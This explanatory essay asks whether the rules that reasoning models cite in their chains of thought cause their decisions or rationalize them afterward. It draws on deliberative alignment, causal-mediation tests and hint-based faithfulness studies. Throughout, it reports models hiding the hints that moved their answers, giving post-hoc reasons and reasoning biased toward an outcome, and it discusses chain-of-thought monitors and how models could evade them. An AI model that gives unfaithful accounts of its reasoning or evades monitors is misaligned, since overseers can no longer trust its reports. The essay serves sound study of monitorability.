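# Whether the rules AI models cite in their reasoning cause their decisions or rationalize them afterward

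## What is a rule citation in a model's reasoning, and how do models learn to write one?

A reasoning model is an AI language model that writes out its reasoning, called the chain of thought, before it gives an answer. The chain of thought often includes rule citations, which are sentences that name or paraphrase a rule as the reason for a decision. For example, a model may write that a policy forbids a certain kind of help and then decline to help. The rules come from a specification, a document that developers train or instruct the model to follow, also called a policy, a model spec or a constitution. Whether the cited rule produced the decision is an open question. The model may have reached the decision some other way and added the rule afterward, in which case the citation is a post-hoc rationalization.

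An early example appears in OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which introduced the method the company used to train its first reasoning models. The paper includes part of a chain of thought from one of them, o1. A user had asked, in a letter-substitution cipher, how to take payments for a porn site in a way the police could not trace, and had told the model to answer in plain text without printing the decoded message. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the question, notes that the user wants help avoiding the police, writes "Let's check the policy", and paraphrases a rule against facilitating wrongdoing. It briefly considers the instruction to answer in plain text, concludes that the user is trying to trick it, and refuses in one sentence.

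This trace could show o1 using the policy to reach its decision or citing it to justify a decision already made, and closer reading won't settle which. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, found the model's manner rather dense but granted that it "gets the right answer, for the right reason, in the end". However, o1 calls the request "disallowed or borderline disallowed" before it proposes to check the policy, so most or all of the verdict comes before the look-up. That order is weak evidence of rationalization, because "disallowed" is itself a policy word and the rule may have influenced the model from the moment it recognised the request. OpenAI also cut passages from the trace before publishing it, so the order we see may be incomplete.

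### Tokens, rollouts and activations

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network takes in the prompt and its own output so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. The same network writes both the chain of thought and the answer this way. Because the answer comes later, it can depend on anything in the chain of thought.

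Because the draw is usually random, the same prompt can produce different reasoning and different answers. One unusual word early on may change the reasoning that follows. Researchers call each complete run, from a given starting text to the final answer, a rollout. On a borderline request, a model might refuse in seven rollouts out of ten and comply in the other three. A published trace, such as o1's, shows only one rollout. Asking whether the model would have refused without a particular sentence therefore means asking how its refusal rate would change if that sentence were removed.

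A little notation makes the point exact. Write x for the prompt, c for a chain of thought and a for an answer. Then

P(a | x) = Σ P(c | x) × P(a | x, c),

where the sum runs over every chain of thought the model might write. The first factor is the chance of writing that particular reasoning, and the second is the chance of the answer once the reasoning is there. If a refusal is equally likely after every possible c, the reasoning is idle, however sensible it reads.

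A rule citation could have no effect on the answer even though the network reads its own reasoning before answering, because later steps draw directly on the activations of earlier tokens as well as on the words. Activations are the long lists of numbers that the network computes for each token at each layer, and they carry a lot of information that never appears in the text. By the end of the prompt, they may already encode a leaning toward refusal, and that leaning can persist through several hundred tokens of reasoning that never mentions it.

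### Deliberative alignment, step by step

The simplest way to get a model to cite a rule is to put the rule in the system prompt, the text a developer places ahead of the user's message. But o1 was citing from memory, which it learned to do through training that OpenAI calls deliberative alignment.

1. Engineers train a reasoning model to be helpful and leave out all safety data. At this stage, according to BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, the model will comply with any request, including dangerous ones.
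2. They give such a model prompts sorted by safety category (violence, say, or extremism) and insert the relevant part of the specification into the system prompt. With the policy text in view, the model writes reasoning that refers to it, then an answer. A reward model, meaning a second model that scores outputs and that in this case has access to the policies, filters the results.
3. They delete the specification from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what remains: request, reasoning, answer. The model now has to produce, from the bare request, reasoning that draws on a document it cannot see. To do this well it has to absorb the document's content into its weights.
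4. Reinforcement learning follows. The model answers more prompts, the same reward model scores the answers against the policies, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

No person writes or labels any of the example completions, which is much of the method's appeal to a developer.

Earlier methods used the specification only to generate labels, according to OpenAI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an AI judges the answers according to written principles. With both methods, the model learns which answers were preferred but never sees the rule behind the labels, so it has to infer the rule from examples. Such a model might refuse the right requests without being able to cite the rule that applies.

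In OpenAI's tests of the new method, o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at refusing malicious prompts designed to slip past safety training and at not refusing harmless ones. But these benchmarks grade only the answers, so a refusal scores the same whether or not the cited rule caused it. The results show that o1's answers agree more closely with the policy, but not how the model reaches them.

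Other groups have adopted this approach. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) lists several that built similar datasets for distilled versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek, which are smaller models trained to imitate its output. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that OpenAI also used deliberative alignment on gpt-oss-20b. Its weights are public, so outsiders can inspect its activations and edit its reasoning, which they cannot do with o1.

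### Why the recipe leaves the question open

Take the fine-tuning step first. Training of this kind minimises

−Σ log P(tᵢ | request, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁),

where the t's are the tokens of the example reasoning and answer. The words "based on policy" are targets in just the way that the words of the refusal are. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off* complains of exactly this: in current practice the rules and the analysis that follows them carry the same importance in supervised learning. The model therefore learns to write the right citation in the right place, and it learns to refuse the right requests. It could learn both from the request alone. In the filtered examples the citation and the decision nearly always agree, so the data give the model little reason to make one depend on the other.

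Reinforcement learning does not directly reward that dependence either. BlueDot Impact explains that the judge at this stage receives only prompts and final answers. Two rollouts with the same answer therefore earn the same reward, whatever reasoning came before it. The reasoning is withheld deliberately, because penalising a model for bad thoughts can teach it to leave them out of its reasoning while it continues to act badly.

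Suppose two models receive the disguised question about payments. The first works out what the user wants, recalls the clause on facilitating wrongdoing, and refuses because the clause covers the case. The second leans toward refusal as soon as it has decoded the word "cops", writes out the clause because its training examples had one at that point, and refuses as it would have without the clause. Their transcripts could match word for word, and then both models would get the same fine-tuning loss and the same reward.

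Citations may still affect a model's decisions. If recalling a clause makes a correct answer more likely, reinforcement learning will strengthen the habit of recalling it. That seems plausible in hard cases, where the exact wording of a policy determines whether the model should refuse outright or give a partial, safe answer. It seems less plausible for a request to dodge the police, which a model could probably judge without recalling the policy. A fair guess is that the same model's citations affect its decisions in some cases and not in others.

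A reward on answers alone can also indirectly strengthen lawful-sounding reasoning, even though no judge reads it. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answers, and lawful-sounding reasoning tends to come before lawful answers.

Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* compares the problem to a school assignment. A history teacher made students write a "reflection" on how they had done their homework, and graded it. The students wrote about seeking out novel primary sources when they had used Wikipedia. The post credits OpenAI's researchers with seeing the danger, since they select on reasoning only in the fine-tuning stage. It adds that current models think less well without a chain of thought. That is a fair point about reasoning in general, but it doesn't apply to every sentence. In the o1 trace, the letter-by-letter decoding very likely affects the response,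 because the model needs it to find out what the user wants. The policy paraphrase could still have no effect.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then misbehave in situations unlike those it trained on. It describes deliberative alignment as helpful but not a complete solution. If a model cites a rule but refuses because of a surface cue such as "cops", the refusal will appear to follow the rule until someone phrases the request without the cue or the developer changes the rule.

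Developers have also exposed the reasoning to the reward by accident. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research criticised Anthropic for exposing the chain of thought of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in around 8% of episodes. This was at least the second independent incident of its kind. OpenAI has reported similar accidents. It found no clear decline in how well monitors could read the reasoning, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. When a grader sees the reasoning, a model can earn reward for citing a rule simply because the citation looks good.

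### What developers want from the reasoning, and who relies on it

OpenAI's public specification, the *Model Spec* (2025), describes a hidden chain of thought that serves "to guide the model's behavior". A rule citation that doesn't affect the model's behavior doesn't fit that description. The *Model Spec* also gives the assistant's own messages no authority and instructs the model not to let them influence its interpretation of higher-ranking principles. The model is supposed to base its decision on the rule, so it reverses the intended order when it reinterprets a rule to fit what it has already written.

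Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models sets a more explicit standard. Claude's reasoning may be exploratory, but Anthropic wants it to be continuous with the final answer and to reflect the true reasoning behind Claude's behaviour. By that standard, citing a rule to rationalize a refusal is a fault even when the refusal is correct.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganises the guidance around five values and relies more on good judgment where instructions don't cover a case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thought the new version was similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Still, a citation of a broad value is harder to check than a citation of a specific clause, because a broad value can be made to fit more decisions.

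Monitors, mostly automated systems that look for signs of trouble, use the reasoning most. OpenAI lists this monitoring as one layer of its safety approach, alongside safety training, behavioural testing and code review. Finding the right rule cited just before an action is some reason for less concern, but a very weak one if the citation played no part in the decision.

Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, call monitorability a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or deploy. They studied two rough proxies for it: how much a model can work out without written reasoning, and how far it can control what its reasoning looks like. Better base models and some architecture changes raise the first, while reinforcement learning and model-generated training data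 can raise the second. They conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they scale. Both trends also make it more likely that a cited rule has no effect on the decision, since a model that can decide without writing relies less on what it writes. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reported that safety researchers already see less visible reasoning in OpenAI's Astra.

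Outside auditors also depend on the model's written reasoning, often without access to its internals. Redwood Research staff read an early draft of OpenAI's report on its grading accidents and published *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Redwood Research also objected that Anthropic's accident significantly reduced confidence that the model's reasoning would reveal an intent to misbehave.

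Users see the least of a model's reasoning. OpenAI shows them at most a summary of the chain of thought, partly because the full version may contain unaligned content and partly for competitive reasons. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5.4 Thinking can also present a plan of its thinking at the start, so that the user can redirect it. Yet the 2025 *Model Spec* commits OpenAI to being transparent about the important rules and reasons behind its models' behaviour. Publishing the specification discloses the rules, but for the reasons behind a particular refusal, a user has only the model's own explanation and perhaps a summary of its reasoning. Both can repeat a citation that played no part in the decision.

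## What would show that a cited rule governs a decision?

The natural way to test whether a citation played any part in a decision is to change the suspected cause and see whether the decision changes. Researchers can change either the sentence that cites the rule in the model's reasoning or the rule itself, and the results can differ. For example, removing the sentence may leave a decision unchanged even when rewriting the rule changes it.

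In 1963, the philosopher Donald Davidson drew a matching distinction for people, between having a reason for an action and acting for that reason. Suppose a shop clerk refuses a refund that store policy forbids, but does so because he dislikes the customer. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, the policy is a normative reason, one that justifies the refusal, but it isn't the clerk's motivating reason. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*, Davidson took a reason to be a favourable attitude toward some kind of action plus a belief that this action is of that kind. He thought that people act for a reason only when it causes what they do. The point also applies to language models, whether or not they have attitudes or beliefs, since a rule can fit a refusal perfectly without having caused it.

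### The parts of the causal model

Take one decision, whether to refuse a request, and list what could influence it:

- X, the request.
- R, the rule. It may stand in the prompt or, after training such as deliberative alignment, only in the model's weights.
- D, the disposition, meaning any leaning toward refusing or complying that the activations already encode before the model writes its first word of reasoning.
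- S, the sentence that cites the rule.
- C, the rest of the reasoning.
- Y, the decision, which is 1 for a refusal and 0 for compliance.

The request and the rule come first, followed by the model's disposition, its reasoning and its decision, and each can affect only what comes later. Within the reasoning, earlier sentences can lead to the citation, and later ones can build on it. A refusal can't cause the citation because it comes afterward. But a disposition that determines the refusal can also prompt the citation, and if the rule did not shape that disposition, the citation is a post-hoc rationalization.

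Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, tested a simpler causal model with three parts: instruction, reasoning and answer. They held the instruction fixed and corrupted the reasoning, then held the reasoning fixed and altered the instruction. On grade-school word problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 74% to 2% when they replaced the numbers in its reasoning with random ones, so the answers depended on the reasoning. On sums of long numbers, the same change lowered accuracy only from 78% to 76%, while suggesting a wrong answer in the instruction lowered it to 23%. GPT-3.5 Turbo is long obsolete, but these results still show that one model can depend on its reasoning for one task and ignore it for another. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) extends the approach to reasoning models by adding a fourth variable, the long thinking that comes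 before the visible steps. Because these designs treat the reasoning as a block, they can show that it affects the answer but not that a particular sentence in it does, which is why S and C are separate here.

### Total, direct and mediated effects

Write F for a rule that forbids something and A for the same rule reversed, so that it allows it. Let p(F, A) be the share of rollouts that refuse when the rule in force is F but the reasoning contains the citation, if any, that the model would have written under A. The other combinations work the same way. Then

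total effect of the rule = p(F, F) − p(A, A)

direct effect = p(F, A) − p(A, A)

mediated effect = p(A, F) − p(A, A).

A rule governs a decision if changing the rule would have changed the decision in the way the new rule requires. The total effect measures this, while the other two quantities describe how the rule affects the decision.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives these definitions and illustrates them with hiring discrimination. An applicant's sex might influence the employer directly, or only through the applicant's qualifications. A court is concerned with the direct effect, so it asks whether the employer would have done the same if the applicant had been of the other sex and everything else had been equal. The indirect effect is how much men's hiring would change if they had women's qualifications but were still men. Here the rule corresponds to sex, and the sentence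 citing it to qualifications.

Experimenters can rarely measure these quantities in people, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. But they can rerun a language model on the same prompt and move text from one run to another. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave a model a hint that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, then placed the reasoning it wrote under the same question without the hint. Reasoning that never mentioned the professor still raised the probability of the professor's answer in all three small models and on all three question sets they tried. Results on two larger models were similar but less consistent. The same design would work with a rule in place of the hint.

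In the formula above, the rule's direct effect is any influence on the decision that doesn't pass through the sentence citing the rule. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) treats the whole chain of thought as the intermediate step and interprets a high direct effect as a sign that the model relies on the problem more than on its reasoning. That interpretation doesn't transfer to a single citation, because a rule with a large direct effect may still influence the decision through other sentences in the reasoning.

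The direct and mediated effects also need not add up to the total. Suppose a model refuses if the prompt forbids the act or if a forbidding citation appears in the reasoning, and either one is enough. Then the total, direct and mediated effects are all 1. If instead the model refuses only when both are present, the total effect is 1 and the other two are 0. Pearl describes a patient of the second kind, who takes aspirin only when treated and whom the treatment helps only in combination with aspirin. The equation that always holds is

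total effect = direct effect + [p(F, F) − p(F, A)],

and the term in brackets is roughly what researchers measure when they delete a citation and leave the rule in place. Anyone who quotes a single figure for "the share of the rule's effect that runs through the citation" is therefore assuming that the effects add.

### Five ways to reach the same transcript

A model reads a request for someone's home address, cites a privacy clause and refuses. At least five causal stories fit.

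1. The citation causes the decision. The model recalls the clause, writes it down, and the later steps draw on it. Without that sentence the model would have complied.
2. The rule causes both the decision and the citation. It tilts the model toward refusal as soon as the model has processed the request, and it also makes the citing sentence likely. The sentence itself changes nothing.
3. A disposition unrelated to the rule causes both. The words "home address" set off a refusal habit and bring the clause along with it, as "cops" might have done in the o1 example.
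4. The citation is one of several sufficient causes. The clause alone would have produced the refusal, but so would a sentence about stalking two lines earlier.
5. The citation is effective, but the model chose it to suit the outcome. A weak leaning toward refusal makes the model recall the clause that supports refusing and pass over the one that supports helping. Once the clause is in the text, it turns the leaning into a firm refusal.

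The fifth story is a form of motivated reasoning, and *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found something close to it in résumé screening. The small model Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates whose résumés were identical except for the name. The name affected which reasons the model stated, and those reasons affected its decisions. Certain sentences, such as a remark that an earlier job was more senior, reliably pushed the decision toward rejection, and the model wrote them more or less often depending on the ethnicity and gender that the name suggested. On average, a regression attributed 77.5% of the gap in decisions between Black female and White male names to which sentences appeared.

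Three interventions are enough, in principle, to separate the five stories.

| How the refusal came about | Delete the citation and keep it out | Insert the citation under the reversed rule | Reverse the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The citation causes it | Refusals fall | Refusals rise | Refusals fall |
| The rule causes both | Little change | Little change | Refusals fall |
| An unrelated disposition causes both | Little change | Little change | Little change |
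| Several causes, each sufficient | Little change | Refusals rise | Refusals fall only if the other causes also depend on the rule |
| The model chose an effective citation to suit the outcome | Refusals fall | Refusals rise | Little change, and the model cites something else |

An unrelated disposition is harder to confirm because all three interventions have no effect, which would also happen if the experiment were too weak to detect one. Confirming it also requires rewording the suspected cue in the request, or adding a vector to the model's activations that pushes it away from refusing (called steering), and checking that the refusals stop.

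Reversing the rule is also a much clearer test when the rule is in the prompt. If the model learned the rule in training, a reversed version in the prompt conflicts with the original instead of replacing it. Continued refusals might then mean that no rule governs the decision, or that the trained rule overrode the reversed one. To distinguish these possibilities, developers would have to train two copies of the model on opposite versions of the rule.

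### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company's system prompt has a privacy clause that forbids the model to give out customers' home addresses. A user who says he is a customer's brother asks for that customer's address. Researchers run the model 100 times, and it cites the clause in every run and refuses in 90. They then delete the citation from each run, let the model continue, and delete the clause again whenever the model restates it in other words. The model now refuses in 85 runs. Finally, the researchers reverse the clause to tell the model to give addresses to relatives, and the model refuses in 20 of 100 new runs.

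So the rule governs the decision, although the sentence citing it has little effect. Reversing the rule changes the refusal rate by 70 points and removing the citation changes it by 5, so the other 65 points reach the decision by other routes. Some of that effect may pass through other sentences in the reasoning, such as one noting that the customer never agreed to this. Some may pass through the model's disposition before it starts reasoning. A model can have nearly decided to refuse by then and still be following the rule, if the rule is what inclined it to refuse.

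The definition of governing applies to individual decisions, and the rates limit how many of those the clause could have governed. Only 20 rollouts refuse under the reversed clause, so at most 20 of the original 90 refusals could have survived the reversal, and at least 70 would have flipped. Only 10 of the original rollouts complied, so at least 10 of the 20 later refusals must correspond to original refusals, and at most 80 would have flipped. Leaving sampling error aside, the clause governed between 78% and 89% of the original refusals, but these figures don't show which ones.

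The 70-point effect is much larger than its margin of error, which is about 10 points either way at the 95% level. The 5-point effect has a margin of about 9 points, so the true effect could be zero. To detect a true drop from 90% to 85% reliably, the researchers would need nearly 700 rollouts in each condition.

Two more runs would strengthen the case. In the first, researchers could reverse an unrelated clause, such as one about refunds. Refusals should stay near 90; if they dropped to 40, the model would be reacting to edited prompts in general. In the second, researchers could reverse the cited clause and paste the original citation into the model's reasoning. If refusals stayed near 20, the citation would have no effect on the decision. If they climbed to 70, the citation would be sufficient to cause refusals, an effect the deletion test had missed. A small rise would be hard to interpret,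 because the model can see the reversed clause and may correct the misquotation.

If 88 rollouts had still refused under the reversed clause, the prompt's clause would not govern the decision, even though the original 100 transcripts would be the same.

### Why citing and refusing go together anyway

The causal effect of citing a rule on refusal is P(Y = 1 | do(S = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(S = 0)), where Y = 1 means the model refuses, S = 1 means its reasoning contains the sentence citing the rule, and "do" means that an experimenter put the sentence in or took it out. Comparing refusal rates in rollouts that cite the rule and rollouts that don't is easier, but it estimates a different quantity, P(Y = 1 | S = 1) − P(Y = 1 | S = 0), because the model itself determined when to write the sentence.

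The difference in refusal rates between rollouts that cite a rule and those that don't can be much larger than the effect of citing it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all requests look dangerous to a model and half look harmless. It refuses 95% of the dangerous-looking requests and cites a rule in 90% of them. It refuses 5% of the harmless-looking ones and cites a rule in 10%. Within each group, the model refuses equally often whether or not it cites the rule. When the groups are pooled, 86% of the rollouts with a citation end in refusal, compared with 14% of those without, a 72-point gap even though the citation has no effect.

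Citations also often come late in the reasoning, when little remains undecided, so they can predict a decision without causing it. In an extreme case from the résumé study, Macar and colleagues found that rollouts containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a no 99% of the time, yet the sentence had a minuscule causal effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. A line such as "so the policy requires me to refuse" probably has a similarly small effect. Deliberative alignment makes the correlation between citations and decisions even weaker evidence of causation, since its training examples nearly always pair a citation with a matching decision.

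### When a real cause looks idle

Deleting a sentence can also lead to the opposite error, missing a real cause. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses an old example from philosophy: Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. It would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown, so someone who tests by removing one cause at a time would conclude that neither rock broke it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. A related pattern is preemption, in which one cause produces the effect but a backup would have produced it otherwise. Researchers have found attention heads in language models that take over when others are disabled.

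Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence at a time from the written reasoning of 16 frontier models. On a set of mathematics problems, Kimi-K2.5 scored 96% with written reasoning and 2% without it, yet removing any single step changed its answer only about 1% of the time. A later line of arithmetic usually already contains the result of the deleted one, and this redundancy explains the figures at least as well as Basu and Chakraborty's conclusion that the structure of such reasoning helps and its content doesn't. Their conclusion that some reasoning is decorative, such as GPT-5.4's when judging the tone of film reviews, is safer because it requires both that single steps don't matter and that the reasoning doesn't raise accuracy.

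Mueller proposes removing causes in combination and inserting them where they were absent. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, used both ideas to score each reasoning step. They first alter the step while leaving the earlier steps intact, to test whether the answer depends on it. Then they corrupt the earlier steps and check whether the intact step can still lead the model to its original answer. The score averages the sizes of the two effects, so a step that is unnecessary in the first test still counts if it can produce the answer in the second. For a cited rule, the equivalent would be to remove the other arguments for refusing and check whether the model still refuses with only the rule left.

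Redundancy doesn't explain every sentence that seems to have no effect. Even on this more generous score, about a third of the steps that the large model Kimi-K2.6 wrote for competition mathematics had almost no effect. Mueller also noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated true simultaneous overdetermination inside a large language model, and that contributions more often add up, so each has a small measurable effect. Borderline requests are the best place to look for these effects, because when a model already refuses 99% of the time, another reason to refuse can barely raise the rate.

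### Influence and faithfulness

A citation can influence a decision without accurately explaining it. Faithfulness is the extent to which the chain of thought reports the factors that produced the answer. In the experiment with the Stanford professor, the hint affected the answer through the reasoning, which never mentioned the hint. A citation can also be accurate but have little influence, as in the example of the brother and the address, where the model named the factor that governed its refusals but the sentence naming it made almost no difference to them. That citation is not a post-hoc rationalization, because the rule it cites helped produce the decision.

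Psychologists have found this kind of gap in people. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked shoppers to judge four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by about four to one, and none of them mentioned position when explaining the choice. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to such processes and instead report whatever seems a plausible cause, which means they can also be right without having observed anything. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, pointed out that almost everyone cites the paper but no experimental programme had carried it on. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes that the stocking study is evidence against introspection at all. A model that withholds an address may likewise be right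 to cite a privacy clause, but only because the clause is the plausible reason and not because the model observed what caused its decision.

A chain of thought can accurately record how a model reached its decision and still mislead, because the process itself may have been biased toward a preferred result. Howe and Carroll (2025) make this point in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, where they trained a small model toward outcomes that its later instructions forbade. Macar and colleagues similarly describe reasoning under a hidden hint as "nudged", meaning that the model really does weigh considerations, but with a slight bias in what it recalls and when it backtracks. In their hint experiments, the word "Wait", which often marks a change of course, appeared 30% less often when a hint was present. A monitor looking for false statements in such reasoning might find none. Reversing the rule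 is a more revealing test, because a model biased toward an outcome will tend to reach it under either version.

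## Do models report what actually moves their answers?

In most tests of faithfulness, researchers add something to the prompt that shouldn't affect the model's answer, find the runs where it did, and check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues (2023) established the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one test, described in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), they reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for the wrong answer. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this ruled out the naive picture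 in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer.

Neither of those models was a reasoning model. They wrote out steps because the prompt told them to. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that training pushes such text, like any other output, to look helpful and harmless. A reasoning model's chain of thought is mostly not under that direct pressure, so it might more accurately reflect what moves the model's answers.

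Anthropic researchers tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint and looked at the runs in which the hint had changed the answer. Claude acknowledged the hint in 25% of those runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that disclosed it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

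In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the design on 12 open-weight (downloadable) reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and another that it came from unauthorized access to the answer key. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of the runs that Claude Sonnet 4, Young's main judge, assessed. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had almost no relation to model size.

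DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgment rate was 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's figure for the same model. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The definition matters a lot. For the professor hint, a classifier that counted any telltale phrase put disclosure at 97.3%, while the judge, which checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint, put it at 53.9%. Apparently the models nearly always mentioned the professor but often didn't present the professor's opinion as a reason for their answer.

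They also mentioned the hint far more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. A rough keyword count found it in 87.5% of chains of thought and 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

A larger test from August 2026 varied the source of the influence. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models contested questions, such as a county vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of which side the user preferred. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails and browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference.

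Because a model can mention a user's preference and then adopt it without saying so, Gema and colleagues counted only reasoning that recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, recorded that decision less often when the evidence came from a tool and when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably make them record it more often. However, the answers sided with the user only about half the time, so some of the matches without a recorded decision may be coincidence.

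Rules often reach AI agents the same way, through a retrieved policy document or a tool's output. If the pattern also holds for rules, a model may follow one without citing it in its reasoning, and a monitor would have no citation to assess.

### Why disclosure rates don't measure rationalization

Hint experiments detect causes that the reasoning leaves out. A rationalized rule citation is the opposite error, in which the reasoning cites a rule that didn't cause the decision. Disclosure rates estimate how often a model mentions a factor that influenced its answer, or P(mentioned | cause). The share of citations that are genuine is how often a cited rule influenced the answer, or P(cause | mentioned). Either can be high when the other is low.

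Suppose a model refuses 1,000 requests and cites a privacy clause every time, but the clause caused only 300 of the refusals. Its disclosure rate is 100% because it cited the clause in all 300 of those cases, but its other 700 citations are rationalizations. If another model cited the clause in only 75 of the 300 refusals the clause caused, and in no others, its disclosure rate would be 25%, the same as Claude's, but all of its citations would be genuine.

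Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that a model could get a perfect score on their measure by describing every factor as influential. They did not test whether models cite factors that had no influence, because their experiments can rarely establish that a factor had none.

If a hint changed a model's answer but the model credits something else in its reasoning, the omission casts some doubt on the stated reason, which is at best incomplete. That reason may still have helped produce the answer, since the transplant experiment with the Stanford professor found that a hint can act through reasoning that never mentions it.

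*Value Leakage* (2026) comes closer to the reverse case, and in a large commercial model. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to make an estimate that could fall on the "good" or the "bad" side of a threshold. In its full chain of thought, the model almost always mentioned an intent to be unbiased, for instance by ignoring the threshold. But it also frequently reached an estimate on the bad side and then revised its assumptions until the result was on the good side. Stating the norm didn't prevent the bias, though it might have reduced it. Testing this would require comparing these runs with ones in which the model never stated the norm.

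### When a task requires written reasoning

Whether a model's text must reflect its computation depends on how hard the task is. Korbak and colleagues trace this to the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models. For each token, information passes upward through a fixed number of layers. Later tokens can draw on what the network computed for earlier ones, but only by carrying that information further up. A result from the top layers can return to the bottom ones only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back. So any calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can handle has to pass through the text.

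In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons and colleagues (2025) used this to explain the hint results. The questions in earlier experiments were easy enough that a model could work out its answer internally and then write a rationalization. When a model can't reach the answer without writing, they argued, its reasoning can be monitored. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) goes further, describing hard tasks as forcing models to reveal their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues more cautiously say that some of the reasoning has to appear in the text, but other relevant reasoning may not, and that a model could in principle use words with private meanings.

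The research organisation METR tested the argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It reproduced Anthropic's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that the hints it tried were so simple that the model could tell which answer they indicated without writing out any reasoning. METR then wrote harder clues, one of which gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. It paired the clues with mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts and whose whole-number answers were unlikely to be guessed, so a correct answer meant the model had used the clue.

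In 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. But a model could pass by showing the steps alone. In METR's example, reasoning that works through the clue's arithmetic passes even if it claims that the numbers came from a dream. When METR checked only whether the models mentioned the clue, they were unreliable even on these complex clues. Models that need written reasoning to use a clue seem to write out the calculation without always correctly naming its source. A rule citation is also a claim about the source of a decision, so it could be wrong in the same way.

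Bürger and colleagues found a further gap. They had small models choose among ten thyroid conditions from a patient's record, and kept the cases in which the chance of a correct diagnosis without written reasoning was below 1%. Then they deleted one fact from the record, such as the patient's sex, and sampled at least 1,000 new chains of thought to see how often the model was still right. If p₁ is the share of correct diagnoses with the fact present and p₀ the share without it, then

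R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is the smallest fraction of correct diagnoses that the fact must have influenced. If accuracy drops from 50% to 40%, for example, R is 20%. For Qwen3-8B, the average was 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for a field about the hormone thyroxine, yet the reasoning almost never presented either as a factor.

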